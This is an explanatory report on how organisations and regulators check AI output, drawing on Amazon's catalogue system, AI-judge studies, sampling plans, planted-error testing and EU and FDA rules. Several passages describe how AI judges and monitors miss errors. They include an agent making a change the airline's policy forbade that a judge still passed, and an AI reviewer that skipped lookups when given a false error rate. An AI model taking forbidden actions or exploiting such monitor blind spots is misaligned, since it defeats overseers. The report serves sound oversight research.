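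### Sending disagreements to a stronger model

Amazon later changed how the models check each other. Arici explains in *How the Amazon.com Catalog Team built self-learning generative AI at scale* that large models were too expensive to run on every product, while small ones handled ambiguous cases poorly. In the new design, several small models work on the same product. Some propose values and others look for faults in them. The system stores the value if the models agree and otherwise sends the product to a stronger model, which Amazon calls the supervisor.

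The supervisor can consult customer reviews, reasons for returns and the seller's history, which would cost too much to retrieve for every product. It then decides the correct value and writes a lesson for similar cases. After a dispute about a knife block, the lesson might be that capacity means the number of slots. Another model assigns the lesson to the right type of product. The system then adds it to the small models' instructions whenever they handle that type, which can prevent thousands of similar disputes.

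Checking continues after publication, as continuous assurance requires. The supervisor also looks for patterns in sellers' corrections and appeals, and in customers' returns and bad reviews. Amazon recommends that experts audit the stored lessons instead of a sample of the output, since the number of lessons stays about the same however many products the system handles. If a value looks wrong, the experts can trace which lesson influenced it.

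Amazon adopted this design after noticing that products on which the small models disagreed often needed manual review. This is a good reason to investigate disagreements but a much weaker reason to trust agreement, because two models can make the same mistake about a product.

### When the small models agree on a wrong answer

Search Engine Land quotes Robert Tekiela, an Amazon vice president, as saying that the company's models can infer that a table is round if its specifications list a diameter. Suppose a seller lists a rectangular garden table with a hole for a parasol, and gives the diameter of the hole. One small model enters "round" as the shape because the listing includes a diameter. The model that checks it makes the same inference, so their answers match. The value breaks no rule, because round is a permitted shape, and it looks statistically normal, because many garden tables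 are round. The system stores the value without passing the table to the supervisor, so the supervisor writes no lesson about it.

Customers may not reveal the error either. Someone who filters the search results for rectangular tables never sees this one, so they have nothing to return or complain about. Customers who do find it can see the real shape in the photograph and have little reason to report the mistake.

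A wrong lesson would do more damage. If the supervisor concluded from another dispute that a listed diameter always means a round table, the small models would receive that advice for every garden table. They would then agree more often while making more mistakes.

This matters because Amazon treats falling disagreement as the main sign that the system is learning. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a table is round, for 1,000 products.

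| | Errors by each model | Disagreements | Errors on which both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, with independent errors | 100 | 180 | 10 |
| Better models, errors still independent | 42 | 80 | 2 |
| Models no better, but more of their errors shared | 100 | 80 | 60 |

Disagreements fall from 180 to 80 in both of the later cases. If the supervisor settles every dispute correctly, 2 errors go undetected in one case and 60 in the other. The worse outcome is a real possibility, because giving all the small models the same lessons makes them more alike. Using several copies of one model would add to the problem.

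Amazon recognises part of this problem, warning against checking models that approve everything and noting that very low disagreement can reflect the models' limitations. But someone has to examine agreed answers to find out whether they are correct. A person who checked 100 of them would find six or seven errors on average in the bad case and usually none in the good one. Even a person no more accurate than the models could help, because human and model errors overlapped less than two models' errors did in the experiment on oversight questions. Amazon includes human review in its design, but does not say in its account which items people read or how often they find errors in agreed answers.

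### How well AI judges detect errors

AI judges seem to do well on short product values. In *Hybrid Generative-Tagging Decoding for Efficient Product Attribute-Value Extraction* (2026), which used products from Amazon's catalogue, people agreed with an AI judge on 99.04% of 4,795 values. Kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, was 0.867. These figures imply that only about 4% of the values were wrong, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with people about 96% of the time. If the judge and the people rejected equal numbers of values, the judge missed about one wrong value in eight.

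Judging an agent's work on a long task is much harder. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated conversations in which AI agents served airline and shop customers. An AI judge decided from each transcript whether the agent had succeeded. Two people labelled a sample of 120, which Im used to estimate the judge's accuracy on the whole set. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. About 43% of the conversations were failures, so the judge passed roughly nine in ten of the failures. It gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice, so repeating the question would not have exposed the problem.

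In one conversation, the agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. The sample contained 11 such forbidden changes. Im also tried stronger judges and compared them with a simple rule that checks whether the agent changed the database when it should not have, or failed to change it when it should have.

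| Checker | Forbidden changes missed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The policy document made the strongest judge reject most of the correct work. The rule also caught all 11 forbidden changes and rejected only two correct conversations, but someone must first specify which requests should lead to a change. It can't detect when a permitted change is wrong, and it missed 25 conversations in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Newer judges may do better, but a company would have to test them on its own failures to find out.

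A checker also needs the right evidence. Im tested a separate safeguard that had to approve each change before the agent made it. In one case it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times because it received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status appeared at character 950.

### Why six judges were little better than one

Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding more judges. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six judges on records of AI agents working with simulated patient files. Ghafouri introduced one error, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test, into each of 416 copies of correct records.

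Ghafouri scored the judges by the share of faulty records they flagged minus the share of matching correct records they flagged. The best judge scored 0.81, and all six together scored about 0.85. The judges caught 84% of the errors on average, and a majority vote caught 87%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently of each other, a majority vote would have caught about 94%.

Voting made detection worse for the hardest errors, in which the agent misreported a value from the patient's file. The average judge caught 49% of these errors, but a majority vote caught only 35%. When most judges miss an error, the vote overrules the few that find it. Some judges also found the error but passed the record anyway: in a review of 40 verdicts that wrongly passed a record, nine came with an explanation that the reported value contradicted the patient's file.

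Adding a different kind of checker, a program that applied fixed rules, helped much more. On its own, the program caught only 71% of the errors. It caught 70% of the misreported values but none of the wrong medical codes, nearly all of which the judges caught. Together, the program and the majority vote caught 97% of all the errors. How many false alarms the program would add is unknown, because every correct record Ghafouri chose was one the program already accepted. The planted errors were also of known types, and real agents may make others.

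The information given to the judges mattered more than the number of judges. When given only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not tell them from the faulty ones. When given the agent's actions and the responses from the patient file, they flagged only 7% of correct records and caught far more errors. Adding the agent's reasoning made them worse at spotting misreported values. For a product catalogue, this suggests giving the checking model the manufacturer's specifications and the photographs, but not the first model's reasoning.

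### False assurances from a tool

The small models in Amazon's design rely on lessons that another model wrote. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied similar reliance in AI models that inspect program code for security flaws. The models received notes from an automatic code-analysis tool, some of which Liu and Gao had falsified. The falsified notes wrongly described a necessary safety check as either present or missing. The models could have tested either claim by reading the code.

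False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code, although some models were hardly affected. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. One model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When told to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the individual false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually detect a false assurance but often did not check for one, much as people in the flight simulators missed failures that the automated aid had not announced.

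Telling the models to treat assurances as unverified worked well at first but failed on new code. A separate checking step was more reliable. Under false assurances, it raised one model's flaw detection rate from 54% to 66%. A second model's rate rose from 78% to 84%, but this could have been due to chance.

A lesson that a listed diameter means a round table would act as a false assurance, because the small models could rely on it instead of checking the photograph. A retailer could have another model test each new lesson on a few dozen products before the system uses it. In some cases, Amazon advises having experts audit the lessons before launch, but it does not report how many bad lessons the experts find.

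### Why a catalogue can tolerate imperfect checks

Most mistakes in a catalogue do little harm, and Amazon can correct a listing without recalling anything. A wrong table shape affects one product, whereas the faulty software deployment in March 2026 stopped some customers from checking out. The catalogue's size also makes it easier to learn from errors. A misreading that affects one listing in 10,000 would occur 200 times among two million, often enough to show a pattern, while a small clinic might see a comparable error once a year. Customers and sellers also provide information soon after a listing is published, and sellers have a financial interest in correcting mistakes that cost them sales.

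These advantages make it reasonable to publish most values without human review, but Amazon's figures do not show how well its checks work. Amazon Science reports that language models save thousands of hours of human review, and the later account reports that error rates fell continuously, without giving the rates. Neither states how many stored values are wrong, how often the supervisor is right or how many errors customers report. Amazon also sells the cloud services it recommends for building such a system, so it has a commercial reason to present the design favourably.

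A wrong value can harm a customer before anyone corrects it, even if the correction takes only seconds. For example, someone with a nut allergy may already have eaten a product whose ingredient list was wrong. Amazon says preventing invented information is critical for safety hazards and technical specifications. For attributes such as allergens and voltage, a retailer could require an exact match with the manufacturer's document and have a person check the value even when every model agrees.

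## Sampling plans from factories and planted errors from airports

Factories had more output than they could check long before Amazon did. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a rule for inspecting goods on a production line, under which inspectors check less after good results and more after bad ones. This early form of continuous assurance depends on inspectors finding the defects. To test whether security staff spot bombs and weapons, airports plant images of them in X-rays of passengers' bags.

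### Dodge's sampling plan

Hryniewicz (2011) describes the plan in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*. The inspector checks every item until i in a row have no defects, then checks only a random fraction f. When a sampled item is defective, the inspector immediately goes back to checking every item until another i in a row have no defects.

Dodge assumed that every item has the same chance q of being defective, whatever the others are like. If the inspector finds every defect in the items checked, and replaces those items with sound ones, the share of items inspected in the long run is

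F = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^i],

and the share that goes out defective is

escaped defects = q(1 − F).

With i = 100, f = 10% and a defect rate of 2%, a run of 100 clean items is fairly unlikely, so the inspector has to check 327 items on average to get one. In the sampling phase, another 500 items pass on average before the inspector finds a defect, and the inspector checks 50 of them. In total, the inspector checks 377 of 827 items, or about 46%, and 1.1% of all items go out defective.

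An inspector who finds only half the defects sees a defect rate of 1% instead of 2%. Clean runs then come sooner and sampling phases last longer, so the share inspected falls to about 23%, and 1.8% of items go out defective. About two thirds of the increase in escaped defects comes from the reduced inspection, and the rest from defects that the inspector looked at and missed. The damage is much greater when quality is poor:

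| Defect rate | Inspected, if the inspector finds every defect | Escaped defects | Inspected, if the inspector finds half | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 0.8% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.1% | 23% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.3% | 58% | 3.5% |

With a perfect inspector, escaped defects never average more than about 1.1%, because a higher defect rate soon leads to nearly full inspection. With an inattentive inspector, that limit no longer holds, and the plan reduces inspection when it should increase it. A manager who saw inspection fall from 46% to 23% would probably conclude that quality had improved. A doctor who signs AI drafts without reading them would record no errors, so the plan would call for less checking.

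The limit also holds only if the defect rate is constant. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a higher limit holds without this assumption. In the example, it rises from 1.1% to 8.2%. Hryniewicz cites a later proof that this worst case would take an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. The demon would supply perfect items during full inspection and only defective ones during sampling. On average, nine defective items would go out before the inspector sampled one, or nine in every 110 items.

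An AI supplier can do a milder version of this by accident if it replaces its model during the sampling phase. Whatever the new model's error rate, an average of nine faulty drafts will go out before a perfect checker finds one, or 19 if the checker finds only half of the faulty drafts it inspects. An organisation that knows about an update should therefore return to full inspection without waiting for the first defect.

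Returning to full inspection after a single defect can also mean constant changes in staffing. In 1951 Dodge and Torrey proposed a version in which the inspector returns to full inspection only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. This gave too little protection against a sudden drop in quality, so they added another version in which the inspector also checks the next four items after any defect. Dodge's own advice, reprinted by ASQ, a society for quality professionals, was to "keep it simple!", but each change made the plan harder to follow.

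Australia uses the plan at its border. According to the Department of Agriculture's *Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)*, importers of certain foods and other goods must pass a set number of inspections in a row, after which officers inspect only a random fraction of their goods until one fails. An older list from the department required five passes for dried allspice, followed by inspection of 5%. By Dodge's formula, an importer whose goods failed 20% of the time would have only 14% of them inspected under those settings, because even such a poor importer passes five inspections in a row about a third of the time. The department says it sets the numbers by each product's risk, so it may have judged allspice low-risk. But a team that stopped checking an AI tool closely after five good drafts would learn very little about the tool.

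For some animal products, the department (DAFF) used to count an assessment of the importer's documents as a pass in the inspection record. From 30 June 2026 only actual inspections count, according to its notice *Operational improvements to the Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)* (2026). An organisation that counts signatures on AI drafts as clean results makes a similar mistake.

Decrouez and Robinson, in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*, point out that the obvious estimate of the defect rate, defects found divided by items inspected, can be biased because the results determine when inspection stops, and they offer a correction. Like Dodge, they assume that inspectors find every defect. They consider this unlikely in practice but believe that their conclusions hold anyway.

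### Why people miss rare errors

An inspector could plausibly find only half the defects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a study of how people search for rare objects, cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

Part of the reason is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. With 50 times fewer targets, there were only about 12 times fewer misses. If the same happens with AI drafts, a better model will reduce escaped defects by less than the drop in its error rate suggests.

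*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation in which searchers have one threshold for how much evidence they need to call something a target and another for how long they look before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and may also give up sooner. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object changes much less. Radiologists and security officers show the same pattern as novices.

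Caruso and colleagues also describe recent experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells, in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. People who check AI drafts rarely find this out, so the effect may be weaker for them. Finding a gun in an X-ray is also a different task from noticing that a sentence contradicts a patient's chart. These experiments give an organisation reason to measure its own checkers' detection rate, but they can't predict what that rate will be.

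Most attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they had not looked at. Studies have found mixed results on whether having two people search helps. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven measures, and only one improved detection. It inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into the ordinary work, but it also increased false alarms.

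Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering the extra targets through the work would be as effective as showing them in a single burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Of the 250 real displays, 10% contained a T. Half the students also saw 50 extra displays, each containing a T, spread among the real ones. After each extra display, they saw where the T had been. The other students got a single burst of 50 extra displays, half of which contained a T. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

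In the later experiments, when students had to look for both T and O, planting helped mainly with whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at items resembling the planted letter but did not inspect more items overall. By analogy, an employer who plants wrong doses in discharge summaries might make doctors better at finding wrong doses, but no better at noticing a missing question about pregnancy.

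### Planted threats in baggage

Airports have planted threats for decades, mainly to measure and train their staff. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately reveals whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further.

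Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images were also more likely to pass a covert test, and their odds of passing rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in planted images found. Planted errors can therefore be used to distinguish better checkers from worse ones, but this comparison does not establish that planting errors improved anyone's checking.

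There is little direct evidence from professional work that planting errors improves detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a simulation of cancer screening, found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. Planted cases could still be useful where a second reader is too expensive, but an organisation should not assume that they can replace one.

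Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Screeners in Buser's study found 79% of the items in covert tests and a higher share of the planted images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some planted images look artificial, which could undermine the method. If checkers find 90% of planted errors but only 79% of real ones, an organisation that relies on the 90% figure will underestimate its escaped defects by about half.

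Familiarity with the planted images can make this worse. Screeners found more of the images over the years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether they had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. As more screeners approached a perfect score, their scores became harder to tell apart. A rough comparison required 93 images per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six.

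These numbers are a serious obstacle for most organisations that check AI output. A doctor who reads 20 drafts a day, 3% of them with a planted error, would need about eight months of working days to see 100. If a poor score has consequences for the person, Buser and colleagues recommend a more reliable measure, which took about 214 images on average. A team can reach 100 sooner by pooling its results. If ten doctors together find 80 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error for the team's detection rate is about eight percentage points.

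Planting errors also takes time, because someone must write believable ones and checkers must deal with them. It can damage trust too. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their results, which gives staff a reason to hunt for planted images instead of real threats. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney advises occasionally planting errors in AI output and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. Coney also suggests looking for real errors that reviewers missed and working out why they passed.

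Unlike a gun planted in an X-ray image, which exists only on the screen, a wrong dose planted in a draft could end up in a patient's record. Software must therefore track every planted error and remove it before release, whether or not the checker finds it. Document checks could also copy the covert tests at airports, which cover the whole process, including the search of the bag, and discourage screeners from assuming that a bag is safe once the software reports that nothing was planted in it.

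A manager can use an estimate of the detection rate to correct Dodge's plan. If the inspector finds half the planted errors and reports a defect rate of 1%, the true rate is probably nearer 2%. Requiring 201 clean items in a row instead of 100 would bring the share of items inspected back to 46%. But 1.5% of items would still go out defective, because more inspection only partly makes up for an inspector who misses half the defects.

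### How long checking pays

Planted errors show how much a checker finds, but not how long the checker should spend looking. Moray and Inagaki objected that you can't call a checker complacent unless you know the right amount of checking. Lijo calculates that amount for a simple case from the search law and the cost of an escaped defect.

Suppose that it takes k minutes on average to find a defect that is there, R minutes to repair it, and c minutes to deal with it if it escapes. In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding a defect is about q/k, and finding one saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays only if the error rate q is higher than

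q† = k/(c − R).

Above that rate, the best checking time is

V = k ln(q/q†).

Lijo's example has k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped defect takes up ten hours and the threshold is about 0.85%.

| Error rate of the drafts | Best checking time | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

The rate of escaped defects is the same in the first three rows because the checker always stops when another minute would cost more than it is expected to save. A better AI saves time but does not make the finished work more accurate until it is good enough to use unchecked. Making defects quicker to find does make the work more accurate. If links to the sources halved the time to find a defect, the threshold and the rate of escaped defects would both fall to 0.42%.

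A checker who underestimates the AI's error rate by a factor of ten spends less time checking and misses more defects. If the true error rate is 10% and the checker believes it is 1%, the checker stops after 0.8 minutes and 8.5% of drafts go out with a defect. Including the time lost to those defects, this wastes 33.5 minutes per draft. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten would waste only 7 minutes. When the error rate is uncertain, assuming it is high therefore wastes less time.

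The exact figures depend on the search law. When Lijo tried other patterns of detection, the share of defects that escaped was no longer constant, but overtrust still never improved the work. In practice, c is probably the hardest number to supply. A wrong colour in a product listing and a wrong dose in a prescription would need very different thresholds, even if the same model wrote both.

Before it stops checking, an organisation also has to show that the error rate is below the threshold, q†. If the rate were exactly q†, the chance of n clean drafts in a row would be (1 − q†)^n. To keep that chance to 5% or less, n must be at least about 3/q†. In the example, that means 352 audited drafts without a defect, all of the same kind of work. By the same rule, the 100 clean items in Dodge's plan would show only that the defect rate was below about 3%.

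An AI with an error rate of 0.4%, less than half the threshold, would still fail this test about three times in four. The test assumes that the auditor misses nothing. An auditor who finds half the defects would need about 700 clean drafts to support the same conclusion. Under the search law, finding 96% of defects takes 16 minutes per draft, so even the 352 audits would take about 94 hours. An organisation with few drafts may find it cheaper to go on checking, especially if the supplier changes the model often enough to make old audits irrelevant.

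### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked briefs with nine figures taken from the accounts of three companies. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time, and its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per missed error. Looking up all nine figures was therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

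When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always checked either every line or none. At a rate of 2% it checked nothing in three quarters of the briefs, and at 10% or higher it checked every line. The model had predicted a gradual increase.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of the briefs were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of them. When it knew the true rate, it made at least one lookup in all 40 briefs and no wrong figure got through. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the false rate did harm only by reducing how much it checked. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

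The experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It tested one model, whose instructions stated the costs, and people at work seldom have such figures. The planted errors also varied in difficulty. Across tests that allowed one to nine lookups, the reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which Lijo had substituted another company's figure, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. A detection rate based on one kind of planted error could therefore be badly wrong for another.

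The result is a good reason not to state an untested error rate in an AI reviewer's instructions. It also suggests that some reviews are unnecessary. The cheaper model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. About 67 briefs without errors would have shown that its error rate was below 4.5%, so at the stated costs Lijo could have skipped the review.

### Random samples and flagged cases

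An organisation can check only the items that software flags as suspicious, instead of sampling at random. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this for SNAP, the programme that helps low-income Americans buy food. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the total. The simulation covered 26 states and the District of Columbia, all at or above that level.

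Chohlas-Wood compared three ways for experienced staff to check cases before payment: checking only the discrepancies an AI had flagged, starting with the cases a statistical model rated riskiest, or checking the flags first and then the riskiest cases without flags. Checking flags alone brought 19 of the 27 below 6%, while the risk model brought 25 and the combination 26. Where the risk model and the combination both succeeded, the risk model typically cost about seven times as much.

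Flags alone failed in eight places because an AI that reads the case file cannot detect income that the applicant never reported. In Massachusetts, staff ran out of useful flags while the error rate was still above 6%. In California, the flags covered enough of the errors to reach the target with about a tenth of the staff time that the risk model needed.

In one variation, staff reviewed the cases in random order instead of by risk. This changed the cost but not the number of places that could get below 6%, because staff would eventually reach every case. Random review can therefore correct errors that flagged review never reaches, but finding them this way is expensive.

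In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 cases contain one error each, and 60 of those errors are visible in the file. As in the simulation, the AI flags 80% of the visible errors, and 80% of its flags are right, so it raises 60 flags, 48 of them correct. At five minutes per flag, staff spend five hours and correct about 38 errors, since the simulation assumes they correct 80% of the errors that are rightly flagged. In the same time they could make 30 ordinary ten-minute checks on random cases, which would correct one or two errors.

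The flags would also give a misleading picture of quality. Staff would have corrected 38 of the 48 errors they knew about, but there would have been 100 in total. A thorough audit of 200 random cases without flags would find about 11 errors and reveal the problem. If the AI became worse at spotting errors, it would raise fewer flags and quality would seem to improve. Similarly, fewer disagreements between Amazon's models can mean that they share more errors.

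The simulation itself depended on random sampling. Its data came from official audits of randomly chosen households, in which state auditors interview people again and collect new information. Without those audits, nobody would know how many errors leave no trace in the file. The AI was hypothetical, and Chohlas-Wood chose its accuracy instead of measuring it. Depending on which errors the AI was assumed to detect, flags alone brought between 14 and 27 places below 6%. The cost comparison also leaves out the cost of building the AI.

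Even under the combined method, staff who checked a flag did not search the rest of that case, and a flag can draw a reviewer's attention away from other problems. Letting staff search the whole case brought the District of Columbia below 6% as well, but usually raised the cost elsewhere.

Organisations can also use earlier audit results to decide where to look next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested this on an AI system that extracts details such as housing and drug use from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditing software learned to sample the weak categories much more often than the strong ones. Keeping a small random sample in every category would still be sensible, because a model update could introduce errors where earlier audits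 had found none.

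## European and American rules for AI that changes in use

An organisation that uses AI can often decide how much to check after release, but the law sets requirements for some uses. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that supply AI systems (providers) and on the organisations that use them (deployers). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices and has a procedure for changing a device after it goes on sale.

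### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The Act's oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products that need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. AI used for Amazon's catalogue or ordinary code review generally falls outside both groups. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, adds that AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component of a product.

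Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
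- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The clause on automation bias only requires providers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, perhaps through a warning and some training material. Nobody has to show that overseers catch more errors as a result. In Skitka's flight simulator research, training of this kind helped only partly, and on-screen reminders made no difference.

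Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. An inspector can check the manual for a warning, but can't tell what a doctor was aware of while signing the fortieth draft of the day. The hospital, not the provider, also decides how many drafts each doctor has to sign.

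Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Both may still make the same mistake, for example if the photograph is blurred. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

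Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and stop using the system if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

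"Necessary support" could include enough time to read each item, but the article sets no minimum and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The duty to stop using a failing system depends on someone noticing the failure, which most physicians in the heart-sound experiment did not do. The logs could help if they record how often users override the system.

Providers too must keep checking whether a system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. This legal form of continuous assurance applies even if the software stays the same and accuracy falls for another reason, such as a hospital's new scanners. But the article does not require random sampling, and a provider that relies on reports from deployers will hear only about the errors that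 somebody noticed.

### When the European duties begin

The July 2026 amendments postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the necessary authorities.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Monitoring by providers (Article 72) | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight of systems for listed purposes (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
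| Oversight of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26 yet. Article 72's starting date did not change, but the article covers only high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 72 will probably have little practical effect before then.

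Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same model. If a company first sells an AI scanner in July 2028, a private clinic could buy an identical one in 2031, and neither scanner would have to meet the new requirements. This gives the company a reason to avoid significant changes, including improvements. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

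The rules for medical devices may also become lighter. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, so that some of the Act's requirements need not apply in full. It can limit Article 14 this way, which might give device makers some relief, but it cannot limit Article 26, so hospitals would keep all their duties.

### Planning a device's changes in advance

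A company that wants to make a significant change to a medical device in the United States normally has to apply to the FDA again. This requirement is a poor fit for AI that the company expects to retrain regularly. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed makers of any kind of device to submit a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA slides, changes consistent with an approved plan need no supplemental application, and the device must be safe and effective even without those changes.

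The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device contain three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** what the company intends to change
- **Modification protocol:** how it will develop, test and release each change
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will reduce the risks

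The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the agency recommends including only a limited number of modifications. Healthcare Dive reports that these should be specific and testable, and must stay within the device's intended use. The company should also specify whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every device will get the same update. If each hospital's device adapts to its own patients, a good result in one hospital is weaker evidence that the device will work well in another.

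The guidance is not binding, but StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, describes an authorised plan as a set of binding conditions. A change generally needs a new submission if the plan does not describe it or the manufacturer cannot follow the protocol.

Article 43 of the AI Act has a similar but narrower provision. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined and documented at the initial assessment do not require a new assessment.

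### An update to a bedside monitor

In this invented example, a company sells a bedside monitor that warns nurses when an adult patient's condition is about to worsen. The monitor detects 90% of these episodes, but nurses complain about false alarms. The company's authorised plan allows it to retrain the model on newer recordings from the same sensors.

Under the protocol, the company must test the new version on recordings of 1,000 episodes that it did not use for training, and on recordings of stable patients. The new version must reduce false alarms by at least a quarter, and the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate must lie entirely above 90%.

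The new version detects 930 of the 1,000 episodes and halves the false alarms. The confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 91% to 94%, so the new version passes. If the company had used only 100 episodes and the monitor had detected 93, the interval would have started at about 86% and the new version would have failed. The company therefore has to set both the test size and the target before it knows the result.

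The company can now release the update without a new application. It must record the change and update the labelling to inform users, according to the Digital Medicine Society. A hospital could respond to the notice by checking the monitor more closely for a while, as a factory returns to full inspection. If the new version had failed, the company could not have lowered the target and released it under the same plan. The company would also need a new submission to make the monitor recommend drug doses, because that is a different intended use.

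This test covers only the monitor, but nurses also notice some episodes without an alarm. Suppose they respond to every alarm and used to spot half of the 10% of episodes that the monitor missed. Together with the monitor, they caught 95%. After the update, the nurses trust the monitor more and spot only a fifth of the 7% that it misses. The total falls to 94.4%, although the monitor has improved. The update could also help the nurses, who may respond faster to real alarms when they hear fewer false ones. Tests on recordings cannot show which effect is larger.

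The plan also does not cover changes the company never intended, such as a fall in accuracy when a hospital admits a different mix of patients. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which can order follow-up studies of some devices, but neither rule requires routine measurement of accuracy in hospitals. Reports will probably miss many failures, because when a device does not warn staff that a patient is deteriorating, the decline can look like the normal course of the illness. Article 72 of the AI Act goes further by requiring providers to collect performance data whether or not anyone reports harm.

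Most makers of AI devices do not use change control plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues, whose research on 2023 to 2025 is summarised in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, called this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. Some companies may have had no significant changes to plan. Others may build on another supplier's language model and be unable to predict how it will change.

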